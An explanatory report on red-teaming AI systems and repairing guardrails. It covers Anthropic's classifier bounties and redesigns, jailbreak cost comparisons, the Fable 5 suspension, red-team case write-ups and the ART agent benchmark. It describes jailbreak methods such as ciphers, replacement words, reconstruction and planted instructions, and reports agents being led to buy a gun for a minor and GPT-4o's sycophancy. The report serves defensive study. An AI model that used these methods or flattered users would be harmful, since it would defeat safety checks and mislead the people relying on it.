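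OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, underwent "regression testing", the software industry's term for a replay test, against jailbreaks from earlier periods. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks and had people inside and outside the company do further testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model itself, but it was measured on a fixed set.

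Redwood measured how long attacks took, and later work has estimated how much they cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The leaderboard compares different products, but a company could use the same measure before and after a patch. If the cheapest successful attack went from $100 to $110, the patch would have achieved very little, however well it did on replay.

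Some developers appear to skip even the replay test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged in 100% of cases, with about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

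The results don't show whether DeepSeek tried to fix the old weakness and failed or never tried. But anyone who had run the public jailbreak on the new model before release would have seen that it still worked.

The omission is more serious for DeepSeek than it would be for OpenAI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for all users in a day because the product runs on OpenAI's computers. DeepSeek can publish a better version but cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

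## One guardrail through repeated attack and repair: Anthropic's classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic can change a guardrail for every user at once. It has done this repeatedly with a family of filters called Constitutional Classifiers and has published results from most rounds of human testing.

### What the classifiers are meant to block

Anthropic built the first of these classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example requests and replies for each category. Software then translates and rewords them, and recasts some in the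 style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results.

The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the reply as Claude writes it, estimating after each token how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. In this first design, the output classifier did not receive the prompt, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for Claude to use in its reply.

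When Anthropic added the classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they should stop universal jailbreaks that yield long chains of weapons-related information. They were not meant to block a single well-known fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent, or to cover other subjects. Protection can be much weaker outside the targeted subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

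Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. They imagine an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a weapon took ten steps and each needed a detailed answer, the attacker would succeed about 0.6% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak, however, would work on nearly all of the steps.

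### The first bug bounty

Before the paper appeared in January 2025, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting failures. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They received ten forbidden questions and looked for one method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them all. A report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

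An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. A language model graded each answer against a checklist for that question. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

In many of the best reports, testers had exploited the grader more than they had defeated the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless. Others got Claude to write replies so long that they happened to cover enough of the checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would be much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest.

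One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a mistake in the surrounding software that let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype had narrowed the gap, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for a commercial product.

Anthropic then expanded the list of harmless content, made the training examples more varied and reset the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from a smaller model to reduce computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. This was a much better balance between blocking jailbreaks and limiting refusals, but the evidence came from a fixed test.

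### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The test had eight questions, arranged as levels. Anthropic's results page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 13,960 people tried it, and that the 339 who passed at least one level together spent about 3,700 hours on it.

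Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, which fed Claude part of an answer and was adjusted for several questions. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and it paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

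The most successful methods included role-play, prompt injection, ciphers and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with everyday words. Ciphers and replacement words worked because the output classifier checked replies without the prompt. A reply about an everyday substance looks harmless without the prompt that explains what the word stands for.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even participants who had beaten seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their methods took further work to apply to a new question.

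The conditions helped the attackers in some ways, though they had only a week. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have patched them or investigated accounts that kept setting them off.

Anthropic says the jailbreaks usually produced less detail than an unguarded model would. The successful answers scored lower on average than the unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions (6.0 compared with 9.6 on the sixth, for example) and slightly higher on the second (4.8 compared with 4.4). Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so they might have extracted more detail if Anthropic had paid for it.

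At the time, people could copy universal jailbreaks for most models from the internet, so raising the work required to 33 hours or more was a considerable improvement. It is harder to say whether this version was weaker than the bounty prototype, which nobody had fully broken, because the questions, rules and testers were all different.

### Retraining for Claude Opus 4

The classifiers that Anthropic prepared for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and were meant to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that these changes might make the classifiers less robust.

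When Anthropic replayed successful attacks from the first bounty, the earlier system blocked 93.1% and the new one 98.3%. Anthropic also tested a rapid repair method, in which a language model writes variations on reported jailbreaks and the classifier trains on them. The researchers split about 16,000 of the first bounty's prompts by date, retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate per prompt fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and checking it took another hour or two.

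The repair also increased false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would help.

The fall to 0.53% shows that the classifier learned more than the exact wording of the old attacks. But the people who wrote the later prompts had been attacking the original classifier and had no chance to adapt to the retrained one, so the experiment was closer to a variant test than a fresh-attack test.

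People did attack the actual release candidates. A new bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and the bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that could extract dangerous information. Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them, but its report doesn't give the number of testers or hours involved. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research (2025)*, FAR.AI says it also found critical vulnerabilities in Opus 4's safeguards and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk. The retraining clearly dealt with many known attacks, but without the hours for each round, we can't tell how much harder new attacks had become to find.

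Anthropic also argued that the safeguards help because a jailbroken model is often less capable. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group could use only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. The unguarded model helped significantly, but the group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group.

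Each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical problems at first and received an extra day to make up for them. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce a model's abilities as much. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this loss of ability disappeared as models became more capable.

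### The redesign of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still worked on the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as computer code, and asks the model to put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The winners of the public challenge had already used replacement words in February 2025, so Anthropic's retraining had not stopped that method.

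More examples could not fully solve the problem because the output classifier still did not receive the prompt, much as Dinan and colleagues' classifier had not received the earlier messages in a conversation.

The attacks reduced the model's capability by different amounts. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, so an attacker might well find a method that reduced capability less.

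Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then tried a two-stage system, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing its reply. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the scores from both stages.

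People attacked all four systems in bounties with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A high-risk break is an attack that gets adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Share of all traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
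| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the breaks in the original design were universal, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find them. The exchange classifier had one universal break, which took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty found none in either two-stage system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk break, which took 30 hours.

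A footnote in the paper, however, reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, which bounty hunters had missed in more than half a million attempts. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no such expert break for the final system, but the earlier result is a reason not to treat the bounty as conclusive.

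Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four. The evidence for that ranking is weak because its one break in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from another's two in 226,000. Even a system with the original design's break rate would have one break or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. This makes it fairly likely that giving the classifier the prompt narrowed the gap, although Anthropic also changed the questions, rewards and guarded models between tests.

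The refusal rate for ordinary users fell sharply from the first prototype's 44%. Anthropic ran the final system silently on real traffic in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the share of harmless requests blocked must be no higher. A biologist would presumably encounter more refusals than the average user.

### Claude Fable 5 and the June suspension

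Misuse is harder to guard against in computer security than in chemical weapons because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Both look for vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and may write exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). An engineer might write an exploit to prove that a flaw needs fixing.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public after people had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak.

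*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers overcautious. They blocked many probably harmless requests so that a jailbreak that only slightly fooled them would be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic called this a "safety margin" and made it larger than for any earlier model. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to an Anthropic figure reported by the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both justified blocks and false positives.

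Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to write prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its main safeguards. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, but the classifiers are separate and would still have been running. The company also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said it had reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

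The first part of this reply follows from how the system is built, because a user can persuade a model not to refuse without getting past a separate filter. The rest depends on Anthropic's reading of the screenshots and its own records, so outsiders have less evidence for judging it.

A different finding led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the US government acted after learning of this report, and it does not mention Pliny in its account.

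On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the ban covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many more. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

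The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic published no count of new attacks before and after the repair, so the patch may have removed the weakness or only shifted it to other techniques. Anthropic confirmed only one effect on ordinary users, the extra false positives.

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that the safety margin happened to cover.

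The company had also objected to the suspension itself. According to F5, a security firm, the company's position was that a narrow jailbreak of a kind that affects every deployed model should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. If governments withdrew a model after every such report, they would have to withdraw every model, and researchers might hesitate to report what they found.

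AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* takes the opposing view that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they concern a high-risk subject. According to the article, Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The argument that novices need a universal jailbreak to build a weapon is less reassuring for cybercrime, because a thief who wants to break into one company may need help with only one task.

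Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but it does not show what else the technique could have found. The comparison is reassuring only if someone also tried the technique on harder vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account does not describe a search for harder vulnerabilities using the same prompts.

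On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the examples themselves did little harm, because a model that people could already use could have produced everything in them. The company's tests only partly show whether the method could have led to something worse.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no shared way to decide how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for computer security, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

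- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

A score of zero on the first question ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if no repair is available soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

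Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have greatly helped an attacker, but finding it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would also score close to zero on the first question. That makes the scale useful for deciding whether to wake engineers at night or withdraw a product, but less useful for judging a guardrail. Even when the score is low, a request that should have been blocked got through, and engineers would still want to know why.

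Another drawback of measuring against existing tools is that the same help from a jailbroken model will score lower as all models become more capable, even if the total danger to the public is rising. Each developer could also point to its competitors' models as proof that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores, so outside assessors would make the scale more credible. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement with the government a "fragile truce".

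### FAR.AI compares the cost of breaking models

In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI tested the redeployed Fable 5 for its AI Security Leaderboard. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, such as personas, encodings and follow-up messages, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects covering weapons and cyberattacks.

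| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers. The leaderboard is evidence that repeated repair can make known attacks much less effective.

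The test provides less evidence about attackers who adapt. A person designed 500 of the attacks but chose them in advance and could not change them in response to each model. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust, because they would cost too much to run at this scale, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they are not market prices.

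The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. If they missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% threshold. These misses are unlikely to change the ranking, given the size of the differences, but they make a score of zero less certain. AI Frontiers reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks, although Sol, like Fable 5, scored zero.

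### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The best public results for those filters had come only a few months earlier, but a guardrail has to become stronger as the model behind it becomes more capable. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find may be an acceptable risk if it reveals information a chemistry student could look up, and unacceptable if it enables attacks that few human experts could carry out.

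The history of the classifiers also suggests that a higher score on last year's jailbreaks would be weak grounds for ending the pause. In 2025, retraining on known attacks raised the block rate within hours, but replacement words kept working until Anthropic gave the classifier the prompt. It would be better to test the old and new filters on new attacks and count how often each one blocks programmers doing ordinary work.

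## How one finding becomes an engineering change

Anthropic's trouble with replacement words is common. Engineers have a transcript of a failure, but they can't choose a good fix until they know which part of the system caused it.

### From transcript to repair

A tester noticed that the email assistant sometimes put a salary from one message into its summary of another, and nobody has fixed the fault yet. Suppose she gives the engineers her transcript.

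The engineers first try to reproduce the failure, using the same version, inbox and settings. If the leak occurs in 6% of summaries, an engineer who tries ten times has a 54% chance of seeing no leak (0.94¹⁰) and might close the report as a fluke. With 50 tries, that chance falls to about 5%.

They then estimate how often the failure occurs. In 200 tries, the salary leaks 12 times, so the true rate for this inbox is probably between 3% and 10%. They also need to try other inboxes, since this one may be unusually confusing.

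Bullwinkel and colleagues say that engineers can usually reproduce ordinary security flaws, explain them and judge their severity, but that all three are often difficult with harmful responses from a model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, and some were unsure how to classify a prompt that worked once and then failed. Others had responses that began with a refusal but went on to give the harmful answer. One interviewee pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no real danger. A report can avoid forcing such cases into a yes or a no by recording separately how often the model complied and how dangerous its answers were.

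The engineers change one part of the assistant at a time to find the component responsible for the leak. They discover that the assistant sends the model twenty messages at once to save money. When they send one message at a time, the leak does not appear in 200 tries. The model was mixing up the messages, but only because other software had bundled them.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which an eavesdropper could use token lengths to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Retraining the models would not have helped, because the weakness was in how the services transmitted the replies.

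The email company has several possible repairs. Sending messages separately removes the cause but costs more. Training the model to keep messages apart might take weeks and would probably only reduce the leak. A filter could check that every number in a summary also appears in the original message, but it would miss a leaked diagnosis. The company decides to pay for separate messages because a leak can't be undone once an employee has read a colleague's salary.

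The engineers also add a test that they will run on every new version. It contains 200 invented inboxes with different kinds of private information, so that it doesn't just check for one salary. It also includes requests to summarise a whole conversation, which the assistant can't do well if it never sees two messages together.

Finally, one engineer takes responsibility for finishing the repair by a set date, and a manager who can delay the release decides what to do if the date slips. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that organisations should track findings, prioritise them, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems. Without this, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect an organisation to fix every risk. The engineer might reasonably leave a minor failure alone, but should record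 that decision so that the next tester knows it was deliberate.

### What a written case should contain

Engineers need more than a screenshot and a complaint to act on a finding. Microsoft's red team describes its findings using five elements. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. The technique is how the attack works, including the steps to repeat it. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that could result.

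The table applies the scheme to two of the team's cases.

| Element | Video-processing service | Model that accepts pictures and text |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that uses AI to process videos | The model itself |
| Actor | Hostile user | Hostile user |
| Technique | Uploading a specially made video file | Putting harmful instructions inside a picture |
| Weakness | An outdated component that attackers can trick into sending requests | Insufficient safety training |
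| Impact | Access to internal resources and greater privileges | Help with illegal activities |

A manager can tell from the weakness which engineers to call, and from the impact how urgently to call them. Testers can usually observe the technique and impact, but they may have to guess at the weakness, particularly if they work outside the company. An attack can also exploit several weaknesses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a single weakness may need more than one repair.

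Where possible, the team labels its techniques with names from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks. A shared name helps a company see when different reports describe the same method. The tester should also attach the full record of the attack, including the version, the guardrails and the number of attempts.

### An outdated component and an undertrained model

In the video case, Microsoft's testers scanned the services the application used and found an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider trick a server into sending requests for them, possibly to internal machines the outsider can't reach. The testers made a malicious video file, uploaded it and checked the responses for details of internal resources.

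The application's engineers updated FFmpeg to a secure version, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment from which it could not reach network resources. The isolation also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, because even if someone tricks the new version into sending a request, the request should not reach those resources.

The flaw was in the software that opened the file, so training the AI model to refuse suspicious videos would have been the wrong repair. An engineer can easily check the right one by looking up FFmpeg's version number, uploading the malicious file again and confirming that the isolated component can't reach the internal network.

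The model that followed instructions inside pictures is harder to repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe a fix, but one option would be to train it on many pictures that contain harmful requests, paired with refusals. The training would also need harmless pictures with alarming text, such as a photograph of a poison label sent by a worried parent, or the model might learn to refuse those too.

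Another option would be a filter that reads the text in each picture and passes it to the classifier that already checks typed requests. The company could probably add this sooner, and it would leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. But it would miss a request conveyed through a drawing, or split between the picture and the typed message. Engineers couldn't confirm that either repair had worked by checking a version number, so they would have to estimate the failure rate before and after.

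Isolation can help with models as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise engineers to assume that a model may produce any output when given untrusted input, and may reveal any private information it is given. An engineer who accepts this will limit what the email assistant can access and send, rather than relying only on training it to behave safely.

One red-teaming exercise can turn up problems that need different fixes, as happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards. A company that sends every report to the people who train its models will sometimes retrain a model to compensate for a broken setting instead of fixing the setting.

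### How human attacks become a benchmark

Human red-teaming is expensive, so companies try to reuse what testers find. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, where a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. GPT-4 wrote many prompts similar to the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the rewriting model refused each forbidden request or made it acceptable.

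This test is easy to repeat, but it checks only the text that reaches the image generator, not the picture it produces. A harmless-sounding request that produces a forbidden picture, like the visual synonyms testers had used against DALL-E 2, could still pass.

A contest can supply far more attacks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to compete for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

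The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a harmful goal and criteria for success. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14 years old, and contestants had to get it to buy a gun. Other goals included revealing another patient's medical records. Contestants could message the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Automated judges gave a quick verdict, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

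About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can include several attempts. By this measure, the rate was 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for direct messages. The lowest rate Gray Swan reported for any model was 1.47% of chats, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Even so, contestants made every model fail in every scenario.

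The organisers then turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, or ART. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario. The limit stopped the weakest models and easiest scenarios from dominating the benchmark. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, they kept 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination must have supplied all five.

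The researchers ran ART on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them with ten. An attack that a person had written for one model often worked on others, especially if the original target was hard to break. One template, which people could reuse by inserting a new harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

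### Why the benchmark ages

A developer who gets a bad score on ART will want to train on the attacks. Suppose training reduces the success rate on the benchmark from 60% to 2%, but new attacks that people write the following week still succeed 50% of the time. The model has mostly learned to recognise the benchmark. A secure model could get the same score, so the benchmark can no longer show whether the model is secure.

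This can happen even if no one intends to cheat. Models train on large amounts of internet text, which may include published attacks. A team that repeatedly picks whichever version scores best will also gradually fit its model to the benchmark.

The developer could train on half of the attacks and test on the other half, but a random split would make the model look more robust than it is. The organisers found clusters of almost identical attacks that worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. A random split would put some of each cluster in both halves, so the model would be tested on attacks almost identical to ones it had trained on. Keeping whole clusters out of training would make the test fairer.

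Older datasets have a similar problem with duplicates. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who had found that many entries in BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, were rewordings of the same harmful action. A patch for that one action could improve the score considerably. Researchers who reuse a dataset also adopt its definition of harm, and few interviewees questioned it. One did, and removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

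The organisers of ART planned to keep a private leaderboard and update it with attacks from later contests. Gray Swan has since regularly held contests on planted instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists one in late 2025, one in early 2026, and others in April, June, July and August.

New attacks make the benchmark harder to memorise, but they also make scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores worse in August than its predecessor did in April, the August attacks may just be better. Organisers can check this by running the older model on the new attacks too, if it's still available.

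Publishing attacks for other researchers to study can also help criminals. After the contest with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which the public can't download. That made the attacks safer to publish but less useful for testing the strongest models.

### The GPT-4o update

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no one turned that warning into a written case.

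The testers were doing what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time and was studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release tests covered neither problem.

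The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training when users gave its replies a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings when it tried the finished update on a small group of users. A flattering reply that earns a thumbs-up in training will probably earn one in the trial too, so the favourable trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The testers' unease deserved more weight because it did not come from those ratings.

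The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up) could now block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when user trials looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and, in some cases, let volunteers try a new version before launch.

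These are sensible changes, but OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, how strongly, or who would make the final decision. Experienced testers probably have vague doubts about many models that turn out to be fine, so a company that blocked every model they doubted would release very little.

A tester's doubt could instead lead to a short investigation. In April 2025, OpenAI could have given an uneasy tester a day to work out what was bothering them. The tester might have described the same reckless plan to the old and new versions of the model 50 times each and counted how often each encouraged it. In the resulting case, the actor would be an ordinary user asking for advice, and the impact would be a bad decision the model had helped them make.

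### Where the process breaks down

Even a well-written case can fail to produce an engineering change. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eleven said that testing began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. Acting on a serious finding that late can require expensive changes and cause a missed deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to save trouble later.

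Another tester's team attacked weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its AI system. The team also generated fake reports of weather disasters. Managers at first considered using these to promote the product on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. According to the tester, the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders had no means of fixing it. Assigning the finding to them would therefore not have led to a fix.

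Some organisations define the problem so narrowly that fixing it can't achieve much. One expert helped test a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to see whether it would repeat them. Engineers can pass such a test by blocking the terms, even if the chatbot still expresses the same ideas in other words. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

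Narrowness can also come from the testers' instructions. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid methods already described online, since engineers would have fixed those. That assumption is risky, because FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One dataset builder in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study complained that many attack methods "only capture narrow behaviors" and was looking for ways to find and fix problems on a larger scale.

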